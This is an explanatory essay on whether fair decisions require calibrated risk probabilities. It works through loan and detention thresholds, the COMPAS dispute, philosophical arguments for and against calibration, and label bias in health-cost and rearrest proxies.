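# Calibrated Probabilities as a Precondition of Fair Decisions

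## Risk scores, calibration and fairness criteria

A risk score is a number between 0 and 1 that a statistical model assigns to a person as the probability of some stated outcome. Banks use risk scores to estimate the chance that an applicant will repay a loan, and courts use them to estimate the chance that a defendant will be arrested again. Hospitals and employers also use them. In the field usually called algorithmic fairness, researchers in computer science, law and philosophy study what must be true of these scores, and of how people use them, for the resulting treatment to be fair.

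A model is calibrated if its probabilities are reliable. If it gives a thousand people a probability of 0.7, about seven hundred of them should have the outcome, and the same proportion should hold among the women and among the men. There is disagreement about how much of fairness depends on calibration.

### Prediction and decision

A score does nothing to anyone until somebody acts on it. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2024), in *On prediction-modelers and decision-makers*, work this out for a bank. Suppose the bank earns α if the applicant repays, loses β if the applicant defaults, and could earn γ by putting the money into another line of business. If p is the probability of repayment, lending brings in pα − (1 − p)β on average and refusing brings in γ, so the bank does better by lending when

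p > (β + γ) / (α + β).

The right-hand side is the threshold, the score at which the decision changes. With a profit of 10, a loss of 90 and an alternative worth 2, the threshold is 0.92. If the bank raises its interest rate until the profit is 20, the threshold falls to about 0.84. Assuming the higher rate doesn't affect the chance of repaying, an applicant with a 0.88 chance would be refused at the original rate but approved at the higher one.

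The modeller estimates the probability p. The decision-maker, who often works in a different department or company, supplies the gains and losses, picks the threshold and is responsible for the consequences. Scantamburlo and colleagues conclude that "fair" and "unfair" properly describe the whole decision system, while a prediction alone is only more or less accurate. Some philosophers would disagree because they think people can wrong others simply by what they believe about them. Scantamburlo and colleagues mention this view but set it aside.

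### Calibration, with and without groups

Write S for the score and Y for the outcome, with Y = 1 if the event happens and Y = 0 if it does not. A score is calibrated if, for every value s that it takes,

P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s.

A risk score is calibrated if, among people given score s, a share s have the outcome. This describes the group as a whole and does not establish that any one person in it has exactly that chance.

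Calibration is easy to confuse with ranking people in the right order. The hypothetical lender below uses a model that ranks people well but is poorly calibrated.

| Score (stated chance of repaying) | Applicants | Repaid | Share who repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 100 | 60 | 0.60 |
| 0.40 | 100 | 75 | 0.75 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 88 | 0.88 |
| 0.80 | 100 | 97 | 0.97 |

Applicants with higher scores repay more often, so the ranking is sound. But all four scores are far too low. A bank that treated them as probabilities of repayment and applied the threshold of 0.92 would lend to nobody, even though 97 percent of the top hundred applicants repay.

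A model can also be calibrated but fail to rank people. If it gave all four hundred people a score of 0.80, it would be perfectly calibrated, since 320 of the 400 repaid, but useless for telling one applicant from another. A common measure of ranking is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score in the table would not change it. A good AUC is therefore no evidence of calibration.

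Averages can also hide a difference between groups. Suppose two hundred applicants receive a score of 0.80, half of them from each of two groups, and 90 of the first hundred repay but only 70 of the second. Overall 160 of 200 repaid, exactly the 0.80 that the model stated, and yet the score is wrong for both groups. Calibration within groups rules this out. With A for the group a person belongs to, it requires that for every score s and every group a under consideration,

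P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s.

A weaker condition drops the demand that the frequency equal the score, and asks only that it be the same in every group:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = b).

Sufficiency requires each score to correspond to the same outcome rate in every group, but the score need not equal that rate. The lender's table would satisfy sufficiency if each row's repayment rate held in every group. The lender could then correct the scores by reading 0.80 as 0.97, 0.60 as 0.88 and so on. Sufficiency is therefore nearly as good as calibration within groups for someone who knows the conversion, but anyone who reads the printed score as a probability will still misjudge the chance of repayment.

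### The precedent in educational testing

Checking whether a prediction holds equally well for each group is a much older practice than machine learning. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace it to the years after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, when people began to suspect that entrance and employment tests discriminated by race. T. Anne Cleary, a researcher at the Educational Testing Service, proposed a definition of test bias based on a single regression line that predicts college grades from test scores for all students. Under her definition, the test is biased for a subgroup if the line consistently predicts grades that are too high, or too low, for its members. This is very close to calibration within groups, except that the outcome is a grade average instead of a yes or no.

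Cleary then ran the check on three state-supported colleges, comparing students' scores on the SAT, an American admissions test, with the grades they later earned. She found little evidence of bias. Later, larger studies found that the SAT overpredicted the grades of black students.

Thorndike, another testing researcher, objected that Cleary's check is valid only if the grades are a perfect and unbiased measure. He also thought the check should have examined "fair use of the test scores, rather than … the scores themselves." Others took up the second objection, and by 1976 testing researchers had written down most of the criteria for fair decisions that computer scientists would propose again forty years later. The testing researchers never agreed on which criterion to use, and their research had largely stopped by the end of the decade.

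### Criteria for decisions, and the COMPAS dispute

What restarted the argument in public was a tool called COMPAS, which the company Northpointe sold to American courts and probation departments. It gives defendants a score from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica compared the scores of defendants awaiting trial in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the following two years. COMPAS calls scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica merged medium and high into a single "higher risk" label and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. These are the counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* for the two largest groups:

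| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk label, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher-risk label, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low-risk label, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Low-risk label, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |

A judge sees the score and then decides, but if we simplify by treating the label as the decision, we can read three criteria off the table. They differ in which people they compare.

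- **Independence**, or demographic parity, compares everyone. Each group should receive the favourable decision, here the low-risk label, at the same rate.
- **Separation**, or equalized odds, compares people with the same outcome. Among those with no new arrest, the share with the higher-risk label should be the same in each group; this share is the false positive rate. Among those with a new arrest, the share with the low-risk label should be the same too; this is the false negative rate.
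- **Predictive parity** compares people with the same decision. Among those with the higher-risk label, the share with a new arrest should be the same in each group, and likewise among those with the low-risk label. It is sufficiency applied to a yes-or-no decision.

| | Criterion | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk label, among everyone | Independence | 41% | 65% |
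| Higher-risk label, among those with no new arrest | Separation | 45% | 23% |
| Low-risk label, among those with a new arrest | Separation | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among those with the higher-risk label | Predictive parity | 63% | 59% |
| New arrest, among those with the low-risk label | Predictive parity | 35% | 29% |

ProPublica based its case on the second and third rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have been labeled higher risk, and white defendants who reoffended were far more likely than their Black counterparts to have been labeled low risk. The developer, now called Equivant, relied on the fourth row. In its *Response to ProPublica*, it objected that ProPublica chose statistics that ignore the groups' different base rates, meaning the share of each group for whom the outcome occurs (51 and 39 percent in these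 data). In the developer's view, what matters is that the label was about equally trustworthy for both groups.

Both sides were describing the same people but dividing by different totals. Among defendants with no new arrest, 45 percent of black defendants (805 people) and 23 percent of white defendants (349 people) had carried the higher-risk label. The same 805 people were 37 percent of the black defendants with that label, and the same 349 were 41 percent of the white defendants with it. Black defendants look worse off by the first measure, and white defendants by the second.

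Even a perfectly calibrated tool can have different false positive rates across groups. The University of Toronto's *Fairness in Machine Learning* lecture notes give the example of a tool that sorts people into a low-risk class, of whom 10 percent reoffend, and a high-risk class, of whom 80 percent do. These rates are the same in two groups, so the tool is calibrated within each. Suppose it puts 60 of every 100 people from group A and 50 of every 100 from group B in the high-risk class, and everyone in that class is flagged. Among those flagged, 80 percent reoffend in either group. But in group A, 12 of the 48 people who do not reoffend are flagged, a false positive rate of 25 percent, compared with 10 of 55, or 18 percent, in group B. The gap comes entirely from the difference in base rates. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of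 Risk Scores*, proved the general result that, except in special cases, scores calibrated within groups cannot also have equal averages across groups for people with the same outcome.

The developer's argument is a little weaker than "equal predictive value" suggests. The last row of the table shows a six-point gap among people labeled low risk, and ProPublica found that black defendants reoffended at higher rates in every risk category. A score from 1 to 10 is not a probability, so the test that applies to it is sufficiency, which COMPAS satisfies only roughly by race and less well by sex. Among defendants it rated high risk, 47.5 percent of women and 61.2 percent of men reoffended.

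The data also contain a processing error that, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. Correcting the error barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, but it does change the predictive values, so the 63 and 59 percent that the developer's case relies on are less reliable than the error rates in the table.

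ProPublica had neither the COMPAS formula nor its exact inputs, but it didn't need them for this kind of check because all the criteria so far use only the group, the score or decision, and the outcome. Such criteria are called "oblivious". *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (Baer, Gilbert and Wells, 2019) repeats a warning made when the term was introduced, that a procedure that seems plainly fair and one that seems plainly unfair can produce identical tables.

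### The claim

The position that comes out of this history is that probabilities must be reliable before anyone can use them to make fair decisions or judge those decisions to be fair, but that reliability alone does not make the decisions fair.

Kleinberg and colleagues call it "clearly crucial" for a risk tool to be calibrated within groups, and add that the tool's other failures may still be important to know about. Philosophers have been more skeptical of such criteria. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, summarizes their findings as broadly negative: few of the statistical criteria are even possibly necessary for fairness, and none is sufficient. Calibration within groups remains the strongest candidate for a real requirement. Hu thinks the usual reason for treating it as one is mistaken, because every person belongs to many groups, and a score can be calibrated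 for one of them and miscalibrated for another.

Calibration alone does not make decisions fair, since a bank with perfectly calibrated scores could still turn away every applicant from one neighbourhood. The claim that fair decisions require reliable probabilities needs a careful definition of "reliable". As Scantamburlo and colleagues point out, when the decision rule is fixed in advance, errors far from the threshold do not affect decisions. With a threshold of 0.92, an applicant whose true chance of repaying is 0.30 is refused whether the score is 0.50 or the correct 0.30. The probabilities have to be accurate near the threshold, but a bank can change its interest rate next month, and its threshold with it, so they may need to be accurate anywhere on the scale.

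## Why fair decisions need reliable probabilities

The simplest argument that fair decisions need reliable probabilities uses the arithmetic of a single loan. Under the lender's rule from the previous section, a bank lends when the chance of repayment is above (β + γ) / (α + β), where α is the profit if the loan is repaid, β is the loss if the borrower defaults, and γ is what the money could earn elsewhere.

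If the bank stands to earn 100 or lose 900, and can earn nothing elsewhere, the threshold is 900/1,000, or 0.90. At 0.90 the bank breaks even, because a 90 percent chance of earning 100 offsets a 10 percent chance of losing 900. At 0.92 it gains 20 on average.

Suppose the model's scores run 0.05 too low for one group and are right for everyone else. The bank doesn't know this and applies the threshold of 0.90 to every score. An applicant from that group with a true chance of 0.92 gets a score of 0.87, and the bank refuses the loan, though it would lend to anyone else with the same chance. Members of the group need a true chance of at least 0.95 to get a loan, and at 0.95 the bank's average gain is 50.

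A bank with accurate scores would have reason to set its threshold at 0.95 if each default cost it 1,900. So this bank in effect treats one group's defaults as more than twice as costly as other people's, although nobody there decided that they were. If the scores ran 0.05 too high instead, the bank would lend to members of the group whose true chance of repaying was as low as 0.85. It would lose an average of 50 on each loan at that level, and more of the borrowers would default.

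A bank needs the probability of repayment, not just a yes-or-no prediction. As Scantamburlo and colleagues point out, a model built to be right as often as possible predicts repayment for anyone whose chance of repaying is above 0.5. A bank that followed these predictions would lend to an applicant with a chance of 0.6 and lose 300 on average. The modeller could raise the cut-off to 0.90, but would need to know the bank's gains and losses, which may change.

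### Miscalibration as a hidden threshold

The philosopher Robert Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning: Against false positive rate equality as a measure of fairness*, turns this arithmetic into an argument about fairness. He considers a court that must decide whether to detain a defendant before trial. Detaining someone who would otherwise have been rearrested is a true positive, and detaining someone who would not have been is a false positive. Releasing someone who is then rearrested is a false negative, and releasing someone who is not is a true negative. If TP, FP, FN and TN stand for how good or bad each result is, detention has the higher expected value when

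p > (TN − FP) / [(TN − FP) + (TP − FN)].

TN − FP is how much worse a needless detention is than a correct release, and TP − FN is how much worse a mistaken release is than a correct detention. If the first is four times the second, the threshold is 4/5, or 0.80. The lender's rule is the same formula with the bank's gains and losses.

Long doesn't think this sum settles the morality of detention. Needless detention may violate a person's rights as well as harm them, some of the harm falls on families and neighbours, and a court may reasonably be averse to risk. But the court still has to set a threshold for detention, and that threshold depends on how bad it considers one kind of error compared with the other.

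Suppose a score of 8 means an 80 percent chance of rearrest for white defendants but only a 60 percent chance for black defendants. Judges who don't know this detain everyone who scores 8 or more. The chance that detention is needless is then 20 percent for a white defendant with an 8 and 40 percent for a black defendant with the same score. Long observes that the judges might as well have had accurate scores and openly detained white defendants at 8 and black defendants at 6. By the formula above, they would be treating a needless detention as four times as bad as a mistaken release for white defendants, but only one and a half times as bad for black defendants. This problem doesn't depend on base rates, since a model can overstate the risk of any group, whether its rearrest rate is high or low.

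Long concludes that calibration is necessary for a fair procedure once decision-makers have set appropriate thresholds. This condition matters because the appropriate threshold may differ between groups. Long thinks there are many reasons to believe that pretrial detention does more harm to black defendants and their communities, which might justify a higher threshold for them. If decision-makers used a single threshold instead, a score that understated black defendants' risk could still produce the right decisions, but Long calls this "a mere coincidence" and does not base the argument on it.

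He also does not think calibration is enough. A bank with perfectly accurate scores could openly require a score of 0.95 from one group and so refuse the same applicant, whose chance is 0.92. People could also object that a calibrated model is less accurate than it could be, which exposes them to more risk of error than necessary, or that someone chose it because it would leave their group worse off.

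Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, reaches a similar view of calibration by elimination. He argues that a manifestly fair algorithm can violate every one of the eleven statistical criteria he considers except calibration within groups, even when base rates are equal. He says only that calibration is "perhaps" necessary, and the elimination doesn't prove that it is. He describes the usual motivation for calibration as the idea that a score should have the same value as evidence whichever group a person belongs to. Long's argument adds an account of how people are affected when a score doesn't meet that standard.

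### What the modeller and the decision-maker owe each other

In Long's example, the judges don't know that the scores are wrong. Scantamburlo and colleagues ask what the person who builds a model must tell the person who uses it, and how this changes when the user also wants to satisfy a fairness criterion. They call this required information the minimum deliverables.

| Aim of the decision-maker | Decision-maker specifies | Modeller supplies |
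|---|---|---|
| The best return | The outcome to predict | The model, its performance and a calibration function |
| The best return that satisfies a fairness criterion | The outcome to predict and the groups to compare | The model, its performance, a calibration function for each group and the distribution of probabilities in each group |

Many machine-learning models produce scores that are not probabilities. A calibration function converts each score into the frequency of the outcome among people with that score. If the model's scores are already calibrated, the user does not need one.

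The second row has stronger requirements because the bank now wants the decision rule with the highest average gain among all those that satisfy the criterion. Under several criteria, that rule sets a separate threshold for each group. Suppose the gains and losses are the same as before, and the bank has a policy of approving the same share of applicants from each of two groups of a hundred.

| Chance of repaying | Average gain per loan | First group | Second group |
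|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 60 | 60 people | 20 people |
| 0.88 | −20 | 20 people | 40 people |
| 0.80 | −100 | 20 people | 40 people |

With a threshold of 0.90 for everyone, the bank approves 60 people from the first group and 20 from the second, and expects to gain 4,800. To approve equal shares, it can lower the second group's threshold to 0.85 and approve 60 from each. The 40 extra loans lose 20 each on average, so the expected gain falls to 4,000. To find this solution and know that it costs 800, the bank needs to know how many people in each group are at each probability level.

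It also needs the probabilities to be right in each group. Suppose the model gives 40 people in the second group a 0.88 probability of repaying, but they actually repay 93 percent of the time. Each of those loans then earns 30 on average, and the ordinary threshold would approve 60 people from each group without any concession to fairness. The bank thought it would lose 800 by approving these 40 people for the sake of fairness, but refusing them would have meant forgoing 1,200 in expected profit.

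A single calibration function for all applicants would not fix this. It would give everyone with that score a probability of about 0.91, so the bank would also lend at a loss to the 20 people in the first group, whose true chance is 0.88.

Scantamburlo and colleagues hold the decision-maker responsible for the fairness of the decisions, but a decision-maker who receives only the model generally can't ensure it. The modeller can't supply group-specific information until the decision-maker has said which groups matter. Building the fairness criterion into the model's training moves more of the work to the modeller, but then the bank has to settle its decision rule in advance and can't change it after delivery.

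### Film recommendations and parole

Long assumes that when a score means different things for different groups, one group will be treated worse as a result. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that this depends on how people use the score. They examine sufficiency, the condition that a given score goes with the same outcome frequency in every group. They define unfairness as wrongful discrimination, in the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's sense. In their two examples, whether a practice is unfair depends on whether it leaves one group worse off than another.

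In the first example, Ann and Bob use a film recommendation service. Each recommendation comes with a score, which they both take to be their probability p of enjoying the film. Enjoying a film is worth 1 to them, disliking it is worth −1, and not watching is worth 0. Watching is therefore worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so they should watch when p is above 0.5. The service's scores are calibrated for women but not for men.

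If every true chance between 0 and 1 is equally common, Ann's decisions are worth 0.25 per recommendation on average, the most any rule can achieve. Suppose Bob's scores are 0.2 too high. He then watches every film with a true chance above 0.3, and his average falls to 0.21. The same happens to other men, so the service discriminates against them.

Equal error rates would not protect Bob. Suppose men and women are equally likely to watch films they should have skipped, but the men's mistakes are films they have a true chance of about 0.1 of liking, while for the women's mistakes that chance is about 0.4. The men then lose an average of about 0.8 per mistake and the women only about 0.2.

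In the second example, a judge uses a label of high or low risk to decide on parole. The only harm Loi and Heitz count is keeping someone in prison who would not have reoffended. If this happens to equal shares of the men and women who would not reoffend, neither group is worse off on average. When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, labels with equal error rates can't also have equal predictive value, so sufficiency fails even though, by Loi and Heitz's account, nobody has suffered discrimination.

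This result depends on how one averages the harm. Loi and Heitz compare only the prisoners who would not reoffend. They acknowledge that when base rates differ, equal error rates don't equalize the harm averaged over all prisoners. A different condition does, and it doesn't require sufficiency either. They also leave open the possibility that violating sufficiency is unfair under another definition of fairness, or wrong for a reason other than unfairness.

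The judge example weakens the case for reliable probabilities less than it first appears to. The label violates sufficiency, but in the main version the judge starts from a score that is calibrated for both men and women, then applies a different threshold to each group to make the error rates equal. Loi and Heitz also mention using a single threshold on a score trained to produce equal error rates. Whoever trains that score still needs to know how often men and women with each label reoffend, to tell whether the error rates are equal. Bob has no such information, only the number on the screen, which he believes.

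### Hiring without calibration

Lippert-Rasmussen goes further than Loi and Heitz. He argues that in most of life, people don't think fairness requires calibration at all. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, he imagines a job with 500 male and 500 female applicants. Because past discrimination kept women from gaining the necessary experience, 180 of the men are qualified but only 20 of the women. A hiring committee judges applicants correctly 90 percent of the time, whether they are men or women, qualified or not.

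| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Judged qualified, and qualified | 162 | 18 |
| Judged qualified, but not qualified | 32 | 48 |
| Judged unqualified, but qualified | 18 | 2 |
| Judged unqualified, and not qualified | 288 | 432 |
| Share qualified among those judged qualified | 84% | 27% |

Researchers usually test for bias in hiring with audit studies, sending employers identical applications under male and female names. An audit study of this committee would not detect bias, because changing an applicant's gender would not change the result. Yet the committee's verdict of "qualified" is much less reliable for women. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks most people would see no unfair bias here. If so, they must either find a relevant difference between hiring and sentencing or give up the view that fair sentencing requires calibration.

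He considers several possible differences and rejects each one. He says the use of an algorithm can't matter, because if a committee and a computer reached the same verdict on every applicant, an applicant could hardly complain of bias in only one case. He also rejects the distinction between prison as a harm and a job as a benefit, since one can equally describe avoiding prison as a benefit. He also doubts that it matters whether the decision-maker is the state, or whether people supply the evidence about themselves voluntarily.

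To show how odd it would be to require calibration in hiring, he supposes that the committee starts giving men extra points for being men. More unqualified men now pass, which somewhat narrows the gap in reliability between the verdicts on men and women. But a man who passes may still be more likely to be qualified than a woman who passes. Anyone who insists on calibration would then have to say that men can still complain of bias, even though the committee now favours them.

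He then turns one of Long's own arguments around. Long argues mainly against the idea that unequal false positive rates are unfair, using the example of a teacher who grades two sections of a course. In each section, 80 percent of the papers that get a B deserve it. In the first section, 2 of the 20 papers that deserve an A get a B, an error rate of 10 percent. In the second, 4 of the 10 such papers do, an error rate of 40 percent. Long says that a student in the second section who wrongly got a B can complain about the mistake, but has no reason to wish they had been in the first section, because the teacher grades both in the same way. Without such a reason, he argues, the student can't complain that the procedure is unfair to their section.

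Lippert-Rasmussen replies that an unqualified man whom the hiring committee rejects is in the same position. Had he been an unqualified woman, his chance of passing would still have been 10 percent. So by Long's reasoning, he has no complaint that the verdicts on men and women differ in reliability.

The two arguments are easier to reconcile than they seem. In Long's court, a black defendant with a 60 percent chance of rearrest gets an 8, while a white defendant with the same chance would get a lower score and go free. The black defendant therefore has a reason to prefer the other group's treatment. Nobody in the hiring example has such a reason, because the difference in reliability comes entirely from the difference in base rates. Lippert-Rasmussen's revised view allows for this distinction. He suggests that a lack of calibration in sentencing is unfair unless it reflects different base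 rates. *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), the journal version of his argument, adds that miscalibration from other causes may well be unfair, or at least a good sign of unfairness.

The hiring example also involves verdicts, but they can be matched to calibrated probabilities without changing any of them. Men who passed get a 0.84 probability of being qualified, and women who passed get 0.27. Men who failed get 0.06, and women who failed get 0.005. These probabilities are calibrated within each group, and a single threshold of 0.20 reproduces all the committee's decisions. So the example is a good argument against requiring predictive parity, but it doesn't show that a fair employer can do without reliable probabilities. It does show how much damage an employer could do with them, since a threshold of 0.50 would exclude all 500 women, including the 20 who are qualified.

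### Errors that change no decision

Even where calibration matters, an error changes a decision only if it moves a score across the threshold. In the loan example, scores that are 0.05 too low change the decision only for people whose true chance lies between 0.90 and 0.95. Bob's errors are also harmless as long as they never move a film's score across 0.5.

This exception is narrower than it looks, because people apply different thresholds to the same score. Loi and Heitz note that if Bob had a good book at home, worth 0.5 to him, he should watch a film only when its chance is above 0.75. A score of 0.8 for a film whose true chance is 0.7 would then mislead him, though it would do no harm to someone without a book.

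If a lender also uses the score to set the interest rate, an error at any score can change what an applicant pays. Suppose the lender loses 900 on a default and could earn nothing by using the money elsewhere. To break even on an applicant with a 0.95 chance of repaying, it must earn about 47 on repayment. At 0.90, it must earn 100. An applicant whose true chance is 0.95 but whose score is 0.90 would get the loan but pay about twice as much as they should.

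Some decisions don't need accurate probabilities. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson, 2025) discusses a system that Wisconsin public schools use to predict which students will graduate from high school on time. The predicted probabilities don't match the actual graduation rates, even on average within the system's three risk categories. But students in the high-risk category do graduate less often than those in the other two, which is enough for officials who only want to know which category needs the most help.

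Derr and colleagues give a separate reason for wanting calibration, which is that it lets decision-makers estimate in advance the losses they will incur by relying on the predictions. Whether the Wisconsin scores allow such an estimate depends on how bad officials consider each kind of wrong assignment.

The ranking also has to be correct across groups. If a school has fifty places in a support programme and the model overstates one group's chances of graduating, students in that group will lose places to others who need them less. This would happen even if the ranking within each group were perfect.

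### What the decision-maker has to know

The bank in the first example went wrong because it didn't know about the error. If it learned that one group's scores were 0.05 too low, it could lend to members of that group at a printed score of 0.85 and make the same decisions as a bank with perfect scores. Long similarly argues that users who know scores have been adjusted can take the adjustment into account, so it may not affect their decisions.

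In *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, Fleisher thinks it implausible that fairness requires a score to equal the frequency of the outcome. He finds it more plausible that fairness requires sufficiency, which means that people with the same score have the outcome equally often, whatever group they belong to. In his example, college applicants are scored from 1 to 10, and 70 percent of men with a 7 go on to graduate but only 60 percent of women with a 7 do. An admissions committee that noticed this would have a reason to prefer the men among applicants with equal scores. Fleisher doesn't regard even sufficiency as a strict condition of fairness, but he thinks violating it can be evidence of unfairness, with a strength that depends on the case.

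The requirements for the printed score depend on what its users know and what they are allowed to do. Bob reads the score as a probability, so it has to be calibrated, at least near any threshold he might use. A lender that has a single table for converting scores to probabilities, and is not allowed to consider an applicant's group, can work with any score that satisfies sufficiency. If the lender has a separate table for each group and is allowed to use it, it can correct even scores that correspond to different probabilities in different groups.

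The argument does not apply to decisions that need no probabilities, such as a school's allocation of places by lottery. A miscalibrated score may also lead to fair decisions by luck, as in Long's coincidence, but nobody could know that they were fair without finding out how often the outcome really occurs. Hu objects that everyone belongs to many groups, which raises the question of which ones to consider.

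The claim is therefore most defensible if it requires only that people can work out the true frequency of an outcome at each score, whether or not the score equals that frequency. A decision-maker who weighs gains and losses by a predicted outcome, and intends to use the same standard for everyone, needs these frequencies for each relevant group, estimated closely enough that the remaining error would not change the decisions. Anyone checking whether the decision-maker applied that standard needs the same frequencies.

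## Settling which outcome the probability refers to

A score can be calibrated only to a specified outcome. "A 30 percent risk of reoffending" could refer to any crime or only violent ones, to crimes or arrests, and to one year or five. It could also be the risk if the court releases the defendant with supervision or without it. An auditor therefore begins by writing down the outcome, population, time span and assumed action. The table lists these for three kinds of tool, along with the outcome that the data actually record.

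| | Hospital care programme | Pretrial risk tool | Child-welfare hotline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome that matters | Serious illness | A new offence | Danger to the child |
| Recorded outcome | Medical costs | A new arrest | Another call about the child |
| Population | All the health system's patients | All defendants, including those the court may detain | All children named in calls |
| Time span | The following year | Two years | Six months |
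| Action assumed | Ordinary care | Release | No investigation |

Each recorded outcome here is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the outcome that matters. Machine-learning researchers call the outcome in the training data the label. When the label differs systematically from the true outcome, they call this label bias.

### How a biased score can pass an audit

Suppose groups A and B each contain a thousand people with a true risk of 30 percent, so that 300 people in each group have the outcome. Officials record 90 percent of these outcomes in group A, or 270, but 60 percent in group B, or 180. A model trained on the records gives everyone in group A a score of 0.27 and everyone in group B a score of 0.18. An auditor who checks the scores against the same kind of records finds that both are perfectly calibrated.

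An agency that offers help to anyone with a score above 0.25 would help group A and turn away group B, although their risks are the same. If true risks varied within the groups, that threshold would correspond to a true risk of about 0.28 in group A and 0.42 in group B. Long described the same kind of hidden threshold, but a calibration audit can't detect this one.

The audit would also reject better scores. If a model correctly gave everyone 0.30, the auditor would conclude that it overstated the risk, especially in group B, and recalibration would replace the correct scores with 0.27 and 0.18. A model that couldn't tell the groups apart would give everyone 0.225 and would also fail the audit, even though its scores, while too low, treat people with equal risks equally.

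Leaving group membership out of the data helps only if the other inputs don't reveal it. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) analyses a model that perfectly predicts a biased label from men's and women's applications. The more clearly an application indicates the applicant's gender, the more of the label's bias the model passes on. Collecting more of the same data doesn't help. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports experiments in which a disadvantaged group could be better off if the training data omitted its members completely, even when label bias was fairly weak.

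Some of the strongest arguments for calibration explicitly exclude this problem. In *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022) recommend that hospitals build models calibrated for every group of patients, then choose thresholds by weighing benefits and harms. They assume that errors in measuring the outcome don't differ between groups.

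### Medical costs as a stand-in for illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) reports label bias in a commercial tool that American health systems use to choose patients for care-management programmes, which offer extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. The industry estimates that health systems apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year.

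The tool predicts a patient's total medical costs in one year from the previous year's insurance claims, without using the patient's race. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of scores automatically qualify for the programme, and doctors consider those above the 55th. The researchers had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, including their costs, diagnoses and laboratory results, so they could check the same scores against two outcomes.

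| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5 percent of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The scores were roughly calibrated to cost for both groups, but at the same score Black patients were considerably sicker, with worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers suggest several reasons, including practical barriers to care, lower trust in the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. A model that predicts costs accurately will therefore underestimate Black patients' illness.

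The researchers estimated in two ways how much a correction would change who gets help. One was a simulation in which they replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally ill. The share of Black patients above the cutoff rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. But the simulation used patients' actual illnesses in the year the tool was supposed to predict, which would not be available to any model in advance.

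They also trained new models on different outcomes and tested them on patients not used in training. These results are a better guide to what a hospital could achieve by changing the label. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Outcome the model predicts | Black patients as a share of this group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
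|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of costs nearly doubles the share of selected patients who are Black, but it finds fewer of the most expensive patients. The right outcome to predict depends on the programme's purpose, which the health system has to decide. The number of diagnosed conditions is also a proxy, since people who rarely see a doctor get fewer diagnoses.

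The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers changed the label to an index of health and cost, the excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758.

### Rearrest as a stand-in for reoffending

Obermeyer and colleagues could check the scores against illness because the hospital kept health records. Courts have no comparable record of all the crimes people commit. According to *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment* (Neil and Zanger-Tishler, 2024), most research that tests risk tools for racial bias effectively treats arrests as an unbiased measure of offending.

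*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined this assumption for violent crime, where many researchers had considered it safest. The study used police reports from 16 US states between 2007 and 2016, limited to incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or White. Police made an arrest in 56 percent of the incidents with a White offender and 42 percent of those with a Black offender. The gap was large for robbery (36 and 19 percent) but small for rape (27 and 25 percent).

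Much of the difference came from where the crimes took place. For simple assault in Tennessee, police made an arrest in 54 percent of incidents in the Nashville area but only 26 percent in Memphis. Within each area, arrest rates for Black and White offenders were similar. But Memphis accounted for 51 percent of the state's incidents with Black offenders and only 5 percent of those with White offenders.

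A person in Nashville and a person in Memphis might each have a 30 percent chance of committing one assault that the police hear about. At these arrest rates, the chance of rearrest is about 16 percent for the person in Nashville and 8 percent for the person in Memphis. A tool calibrated to rearrest in each city would give the person in Memphis about half the score. Fogliato and colleagues warn that correcting a tool using only rearrest data could make its predictions of reoffending more biased.

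The bias doesn't always run in this direction. For drug and traffic offences, they cite ample evidence that members of racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest. So an auditor can't assume that arrest data overstate or understate one group's offending across all crimes.

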